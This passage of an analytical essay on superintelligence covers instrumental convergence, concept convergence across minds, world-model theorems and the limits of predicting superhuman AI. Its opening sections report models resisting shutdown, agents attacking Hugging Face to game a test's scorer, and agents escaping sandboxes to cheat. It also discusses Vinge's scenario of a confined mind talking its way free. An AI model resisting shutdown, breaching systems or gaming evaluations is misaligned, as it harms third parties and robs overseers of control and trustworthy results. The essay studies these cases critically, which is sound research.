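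Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Whether designers' efforts outweigh the tendency to seek power therefore has to be judged for particular systems, and there is now some evidence from systems that resist shutdown or break rules.

### Models that resisted shutdown

Thorstad considers a 2026 study by Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive on resistance to shutdown. Of the thirteen leading models it covered, the three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when it would have interrupted their task.

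Telling the models to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the models were told more clearly to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with their task. It fell to 2% when the instruction to allow shutdown took priority over everything else.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suggested in 2025 that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. The models had been told to complete a task, and it wasn't clear that allowing the shutdown should come first. According to Thorstad, three leading models stopped resisting once they were told how to comply. They also stopped when they were told that they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model trying to survive should have resisted more after being told that.

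The high rates are compatible with a narrow version of Omohundro's argument, in which a system avoids shutdown because shutdown would leave a task unfinished. But most of the resistance disappeared when people made their wishes clear, which suggests that the models were mainly trying to follow instructions. The study is better evidence that the task and its wording affected the models' behavior than that models generally try to preserve themselves. Grok 4's persistence is harder to attribute to the task, because GPT-5 and o3 faced the same one, and probably reflects a difference in training. As Thorstad notes, this was also one study of one task, and no model would have done significant harm by continuing.

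### An attack in the middle of a test

A more serious case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI first said that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In August, METR published an investigation carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, it concluded that the agents wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents spent several days trying to make that program accept cheating.

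The attack looks much more like instrumental reasoning than the resistance to shutdown does. Breaking into another company was useful to the agents only as a means, and they kept at it for days. The attack also shows that a goal as ordinary as doing well on a test can lead capable systems to do serious harm.

But instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with different goals, and these agents were all taking the same kind of test. Their apparent goal was one that only a system being scored would have. Nothing in METR's account of the motive suggests that they were trying to survive or to gather resources for general use. Training that rewards high scores, however they are achieved, would be enough to explain the attack.

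The agents didn't all behave alike either. The full report, which shares its title with Greenblatt's summary, quotes one that decided not to take part because it considered the activity malicious. The evidence about motives is imperfect, since the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and, according to noze, found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic's agents have also escaped from restricted environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. These incidents are reasonable evidence of a tendency among present AI systems, which developers train in broadly similar ways. To find out whether the tendency extends to minds in general, researchers would need to compare agents trained towards very different goals, including some that gain nothing from a high score. They could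 then see whether those agents still seek access, resources or their own survival.

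## Do different minds arrive at the same concepts?

Two agents that both guard their off switches must each have an internal state that represents the switch, but they could share few other concepts. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected much more overlap. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that people could converse with cooperative aliens because both would think in similar ways, though he called his own arguments "very weak".

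### Counting and other islands

One of Minsky's reasons is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. A scene with 50 features, each present or absent, can take about a quadrillion forms, so an animal that treated every form as new would never see the same thing twice and couldn't learn from experience. It can learn if it treats features that occur together as a single object. Minsky thought that the concepts of cause and goal save effort in similar ways, and that aliens would therefore have all three concepts.

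His other reason is that simple ideas are sparse. With his student Daniel Bobrow, he worked through the simplest Turing machines, theoretical computers that each follow a short set of rules. Most of the first few thousand stopped, erased their input or got stuck in loops. All the rest repeatedly made a string of symbols longer by one, which is a simple form of counting. Minsky inferred that any process similar but not identical to counting must be far more complicated. A mind that tries simple ideas first should therefore find ordinary counting long before any alternative.

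Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. If 139 and 145 were the same number, 6 would equal 0 and 4 + 5 would equal 3, and nobody could use such numbers to keep track of sheep. Leaving out 4 would only rename the numbers after it. Numbers with three signs instead of two do exist, although Minsky looked for them as a child and concluded that there are none. They can be represented by three directions on a flat surface, 120 degrees apart, where equal amounts of all three cancel out and multiplying means adding angles. But these are the complex numbers in another notation, so the exception supports his view that searches keep finding the same few ideas.

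Even in arithmetic, minds can use different methods as long as they get the same results. One may count in Roman numerals, another in binary and a third by turning a wheel, but all three must find that 7 plus 5 is 12.

The argument is much weaker beyond arithmetic. Minsky suspected that ideas about objects, causes and goals are isolated in the same way, but had no experiment to show it. Which ideas count as simple also depends on the machine that runs them, the same difficulty that affects the Legg–Hutter score. He also accepted that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can have many variations. His arguments might cover only the early stages of mental evolution, when a species is still concerned with survival and control of the physical world. He thought much more advanced aliens might have concerns we couldn't understand, though they would probably still keep accounts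 of space and time.

### What a good regulator must contain

Conant and Ashby (1970) seemed to offer a proof where Minsky had only an argument. Their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, concerns anything that responds to a changing system to keep the results steady, as a control tower responds to aircraft. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lower when the outcomes vary less, so the best regulator makes it as low as possible.

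A regulator isn't optimal if, in some state of the system, it chooses at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by choosing the response with the more common outcome more often. An optimal regulator may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but it can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has exactly one response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model of the system.

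The proof is sound, but it uses a very weak definition of a model. A guard who keeps a gate locked no matter who approaches responds the same way to every state and always gets the same outcome. By this definition, the guard's rule is a model of the visitors, even though the guard needs to know nothing about them. Low-entropy outcomes can also be bad, as when a gardener kills every plant. Conant and Ashby noted that some equally successful regulators are not models, though these are needlessly complex.

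Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper on the theorem had "the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen on a maths paper. The philosopher Thobani (2024) makes a similar objection in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, and adds that a model must also make predictions about the system, in a form the agent can use to guide its actions. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs that it updates in response to its senses. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. Neither theorem shows that two good regulators of the same system share any particular concept.

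### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove something more substantial in *General agents contain world models*. A world model, as they define it, gives the approximate probability of each next state of the environment after each action. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and its probabilities never change.
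- The agent always knows which state it is in, and some series of actions can lead from any state to any other.
- The agent doesn't choose at random.
- For every goal that consists of up to n steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

In the proof, an outsider could recover the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals and watching what it does. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time, but the experimenter doesn't know this. She tells the agent to pull the lever ten times and gives it two ways to succeed. If it first steps left, the door must open at most k times. If it first steps right, the door must open more than k times. When k is 6, stepping right gives a 65% chance of success, so a good agent steps right. When k is 7, stepping left gives a 62% chance, so it steps left. The experimenter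 can infer from where the agent switches sides that the door opens about seven times in ten.

Longer goals give better estimates. If p is the true probability, the error is at most:

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With δ = 0.1, the error for the lever is at most 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.007 when n is 10,001. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

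The result doesn't hold for an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even though its choices place no limits on the probabilities. If it picks one lever over another, for example, we learn only that the first is at least as likely to work. The chances could be 90% and 80%, or 2% and 1%.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem still holds for agents that choose partly at random, if δ is below one half, and for agents that can't see the whole state of the environment. In the second case, the goals still refer to hidden states, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the hidden world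 at all.

These theorems are good evidence that a superintelligence would have to "know" a great deal about how the world works, at least in the sense that its choices would contain that information. They apply regardless of the agent's training or internal design, which is rare among results about capable minds. But Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

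Two minds can predict the same events while thinking about them very differently. A table of tide times and a theory of gravity can both predict high tide, but only the theory includes the concept of gravity. The experimenter also decides how to divide the environment into states. She recovers a model of levers and doors because she set goals about them, but the agent may divide the world quite differently internally.

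The theorem also does not prove that a capable agent must represent its own off switch. It applies only if the agent can get from every state to every other, and an agent that is off cannot leave that state unless somebody switches it on again. An agent that works well in a world with an off switch probably does keep track of it, but proving this would require other assumptions.

### Comparing networks by their neighbours

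The theorems don't establish how capable systems represent things, so researchers have to look inside the systems. A neural network turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. We can compare two networks by checking which inputs each one places close together. We can't compare their coordinates directly, because the fifth number in one network's embedding doesn't correspond to the fifth number in the other's.

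*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) reports this comparison. Huh and colleagues gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each picture they found the nearest other pictures, for its caption they found the nearest other captions, and they counted how many items appeared in both lists. If the two lists for a picture of a lighthouse have ten items each and share three, the lighthouse scores 0.3. The average over all items is the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is 1 when every pair of lists matches completely.

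Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. Huh and colleagues hypothesise that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They name the hypothesis after Plato, who compared what we perceive to shadows on a cave wall. They suggest that fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on more tasks should differ less. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to form the best representation, if there is one.

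The highest score between vision and language models was only about 0.16, so the average item shared fewer than two of its ten neighbours. This is still far above chance, since two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours with 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a real difference.

In a later test, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, 2025) converted one text model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text in both. They trained the translator to produce embeddings that looked typical of the second model, and to recover the original when it translated back. The best results had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the correct embeddings, where 1 means the same direction. This would hardly be possible if the two models arranged texts in unrelated ways. Failure would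 have been less informative because, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes, translation without pairs works only if the correspondence can be identified from each space alone. For example, two unlabelled maps of a dozen towns spaced equally around a circular lake could be identical without showing which town on one map matched which town on the other.

### Similarity between unrelated networks

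Some measures show similarity where there is none. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger networks get higher similarity scores.

Wider networks have longer embeddings, which raises scores on measures that compare all the items at once. Centred kernel alignment is a common measure of this kind. If two networks produce unrelated random noise, their score is roughly d/(n + d), where d is the length of the embeddings and n is the number of items. With 1,000 items, the score is 0.09 when d is 100 and 0.5 when d is 1,000.

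Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Suppose each comparison has a 1% chance of producing an impressive score by luck. Two networks with 4 layers allow 16 comparisons, so the chance of at least one lucky match is 15%. Two networks with 12 layers allow 144, and the chance is 76%. (Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller.)

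Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the items, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption. They repeat the whole calculation on many shuffles, including the search for the best layers, and count only similarity above what shuffled items usually produce. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappears from the measures that compare all items at once. Models still agree about which items are nearest neighbours, but not about the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast isn't simply between local and global structure.

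Two models that give things the same neighbours, with robins near sparrows and hammers near saws, can form concepts that group clear cases the same way. But where a group ends also depends on distances, so one model might place penguins close enough to robins to count as the same kind of thing while the other does not.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be fairly coarse. Huh and colleagues used a set of 1,024 pictures and captions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) used up to a million and found a weaker link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models. A likely reason is that a small set contains only a few lighthouses, which any two decent models will group together, while a set of a million contains hundreds, and the models must agree about which of those are most alike.

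### People as the common cause

If two networks arrange things in similar ways, the structure of the world may not be the only reason. People took the photographs and wrote the captions that the networks learned from. They photograph some things, such as weddings, more often than others, and they write about what they photograph. The networks may therefore have converged on human habits of attention, which a mind that learned from other sources might not share.

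Some of Huh and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. Vision models trained on captioned pictures matched language models more closely than other vision models did, and the match weakened after further training to sort pictures into fixed categories. But a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, which Huh and colleagues describe, is evidence against it. Part of a network trained on pictures of objects could be joined to part of a network trained on pictures of places, and the combination still worked well, so networks don't need the same pictures to learn compatible features. However, the early layers, which detect things like edges, were more interchangeable than the later ones, and people had chosen both sets of pictures.

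*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the test data as well as the model, so the models alone are unlikely to explain all of the agreement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more numerous as models grow. It recommends a test based on what a system can do with its representations.

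According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematical argument for convergence assumes that each sensor gives exactly one observation for each event and never gives the same observation for two different events. Under that assumption, two things occur together equally often whether we count in pictures or in words, so a learner could extract the same pattern from either. But real sensors lose information. The caption "a red car" fits thousands of different photographs, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that touch could convey an object's shape but not its colour. A superintelligence with radically different senses might therefore never form some of our concepts, and might form others we have no use for.

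### Chess without human teachers

To separate the influence of the world from that of people, researchers need a capable system that learned nothing from human examples. One such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself until it was far stronger than any person.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network. The researchers calculated the values of concepts such as material advantage and king safety for many positions, then tested whether a simple formula could predict those values from the activity in each layer. For many concepts it could, and the predictions improved as AlphaZero trained. AlphaZero learned without human games, so shared training data can't explain why it arrived at some of the same ideas as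 human players. Their opening play developed in opposite directions, though. Recorded human games began with a strong preference for one opening move and became more varied over the centuries, whereas AlphaZero began by trying everything and narrowed its choices.

This method has two limits. A formula may extract information that the network never uses to choose a move, and the method finds only the concepts that researchers already know to look for.

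In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal space, and looked for directions that distinguish the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones and that could be taught. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it and checked whether that version then chose better moves in new positions.

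Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new positions based on the same concepts, and all four did better than they had the first time. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier positions, because the study had only four players and compared each one only with their own earlier score. Still, the result suggests that people can learn a machine's concept even when it is new to them.

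The study can't show how common such concepts are, because Schut and colleagues discarded those that a weaker program couldn't learn. Whether people could never learn some of the discarded concepts is a separate question. Chess is also an unusually favourable case for finding shared concepts, since people and AlphaZero play by the same rules on the same board. Even in a board game, a strong program can lack a concept that people find easy, as KataGo's failure to protect rings of its stones in Go suggests.

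### Minds that can exchange more

Minsky's economic argument can also be used against his conclusion, because if shared limits lead minds to the same concepts, different limits may lead them to different ones. Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist at Cambridge, builds on this idea in an argument reported by Genewein and colleagues, which holds that human abstractions are coarse because we communicate slowly. He estimates that people communicate at about 2,000 bits a minute. At that rate, it would take nearly a year to pass on a billion bits, which a fast network link can send in a second.

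A doctor can't recite a week of temperature readings to a colleague, so she says that the patient has a fever. Two machines could exchange all the readings and everything else they had recorded about the patient, and might never need the concept of fever. If they grouped patients some other way, the grouping might take a thousand numbers to describe and have no name in any language.

However, higher bandwidth doesn't remove the need for abstraction. A scene with 300 features that may be present or absent can take more forms than there are atoms in the observable universe, and no machine can learn about each form separately, however fast its connections. Lawrence's argument is therefore a reason to expect finer or stranger abstractions, but not a mind without any. The reply from Genewein and colleagues about models trained on human data is reasonable for current systems. It would be less reassuring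 if developers let machines communicate in their own code and rewarded only the results, because training would then put less pressure on the machines to keep human categories.

The claim that different minds arrive at the same concepts is much more plausible for some concepts than for others. A superintelligence would have to agree with us about arithmetic, and to succeed at long tasks in our world it would need accurate expectations about the things involved. If it learned from human text and pictures, it would probably also group many familiar things as we do. We have much less reason to expect it to draw the same boundaries around vague categories or find the same abstractions useful. It might understand exactly what people mean by "harm" and still use a quite different category when it plans.

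## Can anything be known about a mind that people could not understand?

People could probably learn to deal with a superintelligence that divided the world into slightly different categories from ours. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected a much greater difference. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". If he was right, theories of intelligence will fail when we need them to predict what a superintelligence will do.

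### Vinge's barrier

Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can imagine the results of an action before they take it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought that machines able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would leave us as far behind as we have left the lower animals. He wrote that he had only analogies to suggest what might happen a month or two after such machines appeared.

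He distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human mind but faster, while a strongly superhuman one is also better in some further way, which he found hard to specify. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience. The barrier to prediction is much more plausible for strongly superhuman minds than for weakly superhuman ones, because we already know something about how people behave when they have plenty of time to think.

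Vinge didn't treat the barrier as absolute. He confidently predicted that nobody could safely confine even a weakly superhuman mind. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would have a year to plan for every 32 seconds of their time, and could eventually offer "helpful advice" that would also set it free. This assumes that the mind wants to get out. By 1998, in an email debate, he claimed only that superhuman intelligence would produce progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, and he ranked several scenarios by likelihood.

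*Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes a good reply to the strong version of Vinge's claim. Hal Finney took up the comparison of people to insects. Butterflies don't understand us, but they avoid large animals, including people who want to catch them. Lice and cockroaches thrive around us. These insects' instincts amount to a crude model of people that is accurate about the few things it covers. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict some aspects of a superior mind's behaviour without understanding its thoughts.

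The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because insects' instincts work only after their ancestors lived among large animals for millions of years, and we have no such history with superintelligence. Those instincts also help an insect predict what people do at close range, but not the decisions that matter most to its survival, such as a farmer's decision to plough up a butterfly's meadow.

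The philosopher Colin McGinn called a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a truth if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that truth. He thought that people might be closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. A review in The New York Review of Books of a book by the philosopher Thomas Nagel gives the usual comparison, that a dog can't understand calculus, and perhaps we can't grasp the concepts of a more advanced physics. If so, we might also be closed to some of what a superintelligence thinks, but that wouldn't by itself prevent us from predicting what it will do.

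### Predicting the win but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explains how such predictions are possible. He can't predict Garry Kasparov's next move in a game against an ordinary grandmaster. For either player, he would guess the best move he could find. Yet he can predict that the game will end in one of the vast number of winning positions for Kasparov.

He gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. That confidence requires him to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

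Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. Suppose a novice has no idea what Deep Blue will do, and gives each of its 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The novice's forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, but the novice should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a fair chance against RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests a strength that the novice missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

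A commenter on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objects that outcomes can be predictable without any intelligence. Nobody can predict one toss of a fair coin, but in 10,000 tosses the share of heads will fall between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. This is true, but that prediction follows from the probabilities of the single tosses. The forecast that Kasparov will win doesn't follow from the novice's probabilities for his moves, because it depends on knowing that he is trying to win. Coins don't correct for a run of tails the way the friend finds another route to the airport when a road is closed.

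This reasoning refutes the claim that we can know nothing about a mind more capable than our own. But it holds only under strict conditions, which are easy to meet in chess and hard for a superintelligence.

To predict an outcome from an agent's skill, we must also know its goal. If Kasparov were letting a child win, we would predict the wrong result from his skill alone. We can normally infer what a chess player wants from the rules and customs of the game, but we have nothing comparable for a superintelligence. Arbital suggests that we may sometimes be surer of an agent's means than of its ends. Someone who found a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it was built to move energy efficiently, without knowing what the energy was for. This guess depends on already knowing what such cables do. Predicting the means before the machine exists requires the further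 assumptions behind instrumental convergence.

We also need evidence of skill in the same setting. Researchers trained a program that beat KataGo by exploiting its weaknesses, even though amateurs could beat that program. Before then, people would have expected KataGo to beat any opponent that amateurs could beat. A superintelligence could have an excellent record in research and none in negotiating with governments. We might reasonably expect it to negotiate well too, but we would be generalising from other tasks, so the forecast would be less certain than one based on a record of negotiating.

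Even a correct forecast based on a mind's goal covers only what the goal specifies. Yudkowsky can predict that he will reach the airport without knowing whether his friend will speed through a school zone on the way. We may care more about how a powerful AI system pursues its goal than about whether it succeeds.

How unpredictable a mind is also depends on its setting. As Yudkowsky notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The novice knows this because the program can act only by naming moves. An AI system with access to the internet has far more options, so people can rule out much less.

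### Could a way of thinking be wholly alien?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of a completely alien way of thinking even makes sense. His target was the "conceptual scheme", a system of categories that supposedly organises experience and may differ from one group to another. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued roughly as follows:

1. If two groups have different conceptual schemes, neither can translate the other's language. If they can translate it, they share a scheme.
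2. Speaking a language requires many precise beliefs and intentions. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to present himself as believing it.
3. An observer can hardly attribute such precise beliefs to a speaker without translating what the speaker says.
4. So an observer who can translate nothing has no good reason to think that the noises or signals are a language at all.
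5. The idea of a language that we could never translate at all therefore makes no sense.

Davidson considered a way round this. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian directly. Enough small differences might add up to a scheme wholly alien to ours. He replied that we would have to know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, and the results made no sense to us, we should wonder whether we had understood their word for "translating".

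The last step is the weak point, because our failure to recognise something as a language doesn't show that it isn't one. A lecture is still language even though a dog can't recognise it as such. Davidson therefore needed a further argument, about truth. An alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable, and he held that we don't understand what truth is for a language apart from translation. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who explained truth by pairing sentences with their translations. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson thought that if we can't translate a sentence in this way, we don't understand what it would mean for that sentence to be true.

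In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel replied to Davidson, whom he took to be committed to the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) sets out the reply. People with a permanent mental age of nine can't conceive of some things that other adults can, yet those things exist. There could be beings as far above us as we are above these people, so there may be truths we could never grasp. We can still form the general idea that such truths exist, because the concept of existence doesn't require a detailed idea of what exists.

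Edward finds this unconvincing as an answer to Davidson, because Nagel explains why the view is natural but doesn't discuss the argument from Tarski. Edward offers a better case, in which a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. The explanation uses only concepts the child has, such as "king" and "move", but the child can't follow it. Suppose tests show that the child will never be able to follow explanations this complex. Some truths would then be out of the child's reach even though the child has all the words and concepts needed to express them.

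Davidson could therefore be right that our language can express every truth, even if Nagel is right that we can't understand them all. I see no remaining conflict between them on the question that matters for superintelligence.

A system that learned from human text would be at least partly translatable. The more likely difficulty is that nobody could follow its writing as a whole, even though each sentence was in plain English.

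### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any truths are beyond human understanding, arguing in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can explain anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his answer to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can make up for that, as pencil and paper have for centuries.

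Deutsch also holds that an AI capable of explanation would be a universal explainer like us. If so, a superintelligence could be only weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense, thinking faster and remembering more than we do. Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed is not a counterexample, because Deutsch doesn't claim that dogs are universal explainers.

The theory of computation gives the claim some support. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any calculation that a computer can, by following its program one step at a time. But a person can carry out the steps without understanding them. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* recalls that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic, but with no idea why he was doing it. Edward's chess example raises the same problem for Deutsch, since the child can check that each move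 is legal and still not see why the checkmate is unavoidable.

An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast challenged Deutsch with a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people can't do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. The interviewer asked whether Deutsch's theory fails if these adults couldn't explain quantum computing. The survey alone can't settle this, because poor schooling or unfamiliarity with English could explain many of the low scores. Nagel's example is harder to dismiss, because Nagel stipulates that no teaching would help. Deutsch would have to show that normal adults have crossed a threshold beyond which a mind can understand anything that can be explained, and that doesn't follow from the universality of computation.

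### Out of reach in practice or in principle

Something is beyond our understanding in practice if more time, better tools or better teaching would let us understand it. It is beyond us in principle if we would need a different kind of mind to understand it. Someone who has never seen snow may be unable to imagine it falling but can learn to, whereas Edward's child can't learn to follow the checkmate without becoming a different kind of thinker.

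Much of what people don't understand about present AI systems may be out of reach only in practice. As Genewein and colleagues point out, we have the full algorithmic description of an AI system, and can copy it, halt it and restart it. Researchers can therefore give identical copies slightly different inputs and compare the results, which nobody can do with a brain. But these systems do too much arithmetic for a person to follow. A computer can do a trillion steps in less than a second, and a person retracing them at one step a second would need almost 32,000 years. To understand such a system, people need a shorter description of it, and nobody knows whether a short, accurate one would exist for a superintelligence.

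When people repeatedly fail to understand something, we can't tell from those failures whether it is very hard to understand or permanently beyond us. Grandmasters did learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, so the strangeness of an idea doesn't prove that people can never understand it. For many decisions, the distinction hardly matters. If it would take a century to understand why a system recommends a policy, and a government must decide this week, the explanation might as well be impossible to understand.

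People can also know that a result is correct without understanding it. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A mathematician can rely on a theorem whose proof she can't follow if she has checked that the formal statement means what she thinks it means. Few claims outside mathematics can be checked so completely by machine. For example, no such check exists for a claim that a new economic policy will make people happier.

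### Limits that apply to any mind

Some constraints apply to any mind, however it works, so people can know that a superintelligence is subject to them without understanding it. Genewein and colleagues list several kinds of constraint and conclude that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. The examples below illustrate five of these kinds.

| Kind of limit | Example of what it rules out | What it leaves open |
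|---|---|---|
| Physics | Sending a question from Earth to Mars and getting a reply in under six minutes | Acting through a machine already on Mars |
| Real time | Watching how patients fare over five years in less than five years | Simulating the patients, if the simulation is accurate enough |
| Missing information | Guessing a random 20-digit code with a better chance than 1 in 10^20 | Persuading someone to reveal the code |
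| Computability | A program that correctly predicts, for every program, whether it will ever stop | Correct predictions for many particular programs |
| Complexity | Fast exact solutions to every case of certain problems, if a widely believed conjecture is true | Fast solutions to many cases, or answers that are nearly the best |

The limit on computability has a short proof. Suppose a program, the predictor, could always tell whether another program would stop. Someone could then write a second program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. The predictor would be wrong either way, so it can't exist. The proof applies to any mind that a computer could run. Most researchers assume that this includes every physical mind, although the physicist Roger Penrose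 has suggested that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate.

Missing information can limit forecasts even when computing power is plentiful. Suppose small errors in a weather model double every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once they have grown about a thousandfold. The forecast is then useful for 20 days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would add only another 20 days, and a more intelligent forecaster with the original measurements could not gain those extra days.

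Physical limits can be extremely loose. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a data centre that uses a gigawatt could erase at most about 3 × 10^29 bits a second. Present hardware is far below that limit, which therefore allows for machines vastly more powerful than any we have.

It is easy to take too much reassurance from the limits that computational complexity places on a mind. Ordinary computers can quickly find the shortest route for a salesman who has to visit 30 towns and return home, even though there are more than 10^30 routes and checking them all at a billion billion per second would take over 100,000 years. Good algorithms rule out most routes without checking them. Genewein and colleagues caution that such limits often concern the worst case, and that approximate methods can do well with far less computation.

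They also warn that it is hard to infer from these limits whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain, or restore the pre-industrial climate and wildlife. None of the limits in the table clearly rules out a cure for ageing, but that doesn't show that a cure is possible or how long the experiments would take. AIXI sets an upper bound on the Legg–Hutter score, but that bound also doesn't settle what any system can do in a particular laboratory.

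The limits become more informative in small, closed settings. Two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, so no superintelligence could beat a person who knows the right replies. We can be certain of this without knowing anything about how the superintelligence thinks, because we know every possible position. Arbital accepts that superhuman play is impossible in such a simple domain. To rely on such a guarantee, people would have to keep the system within a setting they fully understood, but most useful work takes place outside such settings.

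### From ignorance to alarm or reassurance

Total scepticism about superhuman minds justifies neither alarm nor reassurance. It can seem to justify alarm because a mind we know nothing about might do anything, or reassurance because warnings about it would be guesswork. Vinge described both the extinction of humanity and a golden age in which people could live almost as long as the universe, and someone who knew nothing about superhuman minds would have no reason to expect one more than the other.

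A sceptic also cannot get a probability by treating all outcomes as equally likely, because the result depends entirely on how the sceptic divides them. If the outcomes are that people survive or die out, extinction gets a probability of one half. If they are that people flourish, survive in poor conditions or die out, it gets one third.

A sceptic might still recommend caution because extinction would be irreversible. This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on knowing that a superintelligence could plausibly cause extinction and that waiting would be less dangerous. Someone who accepts those premises is no longer a total sceptic and has to defend them with evidence.

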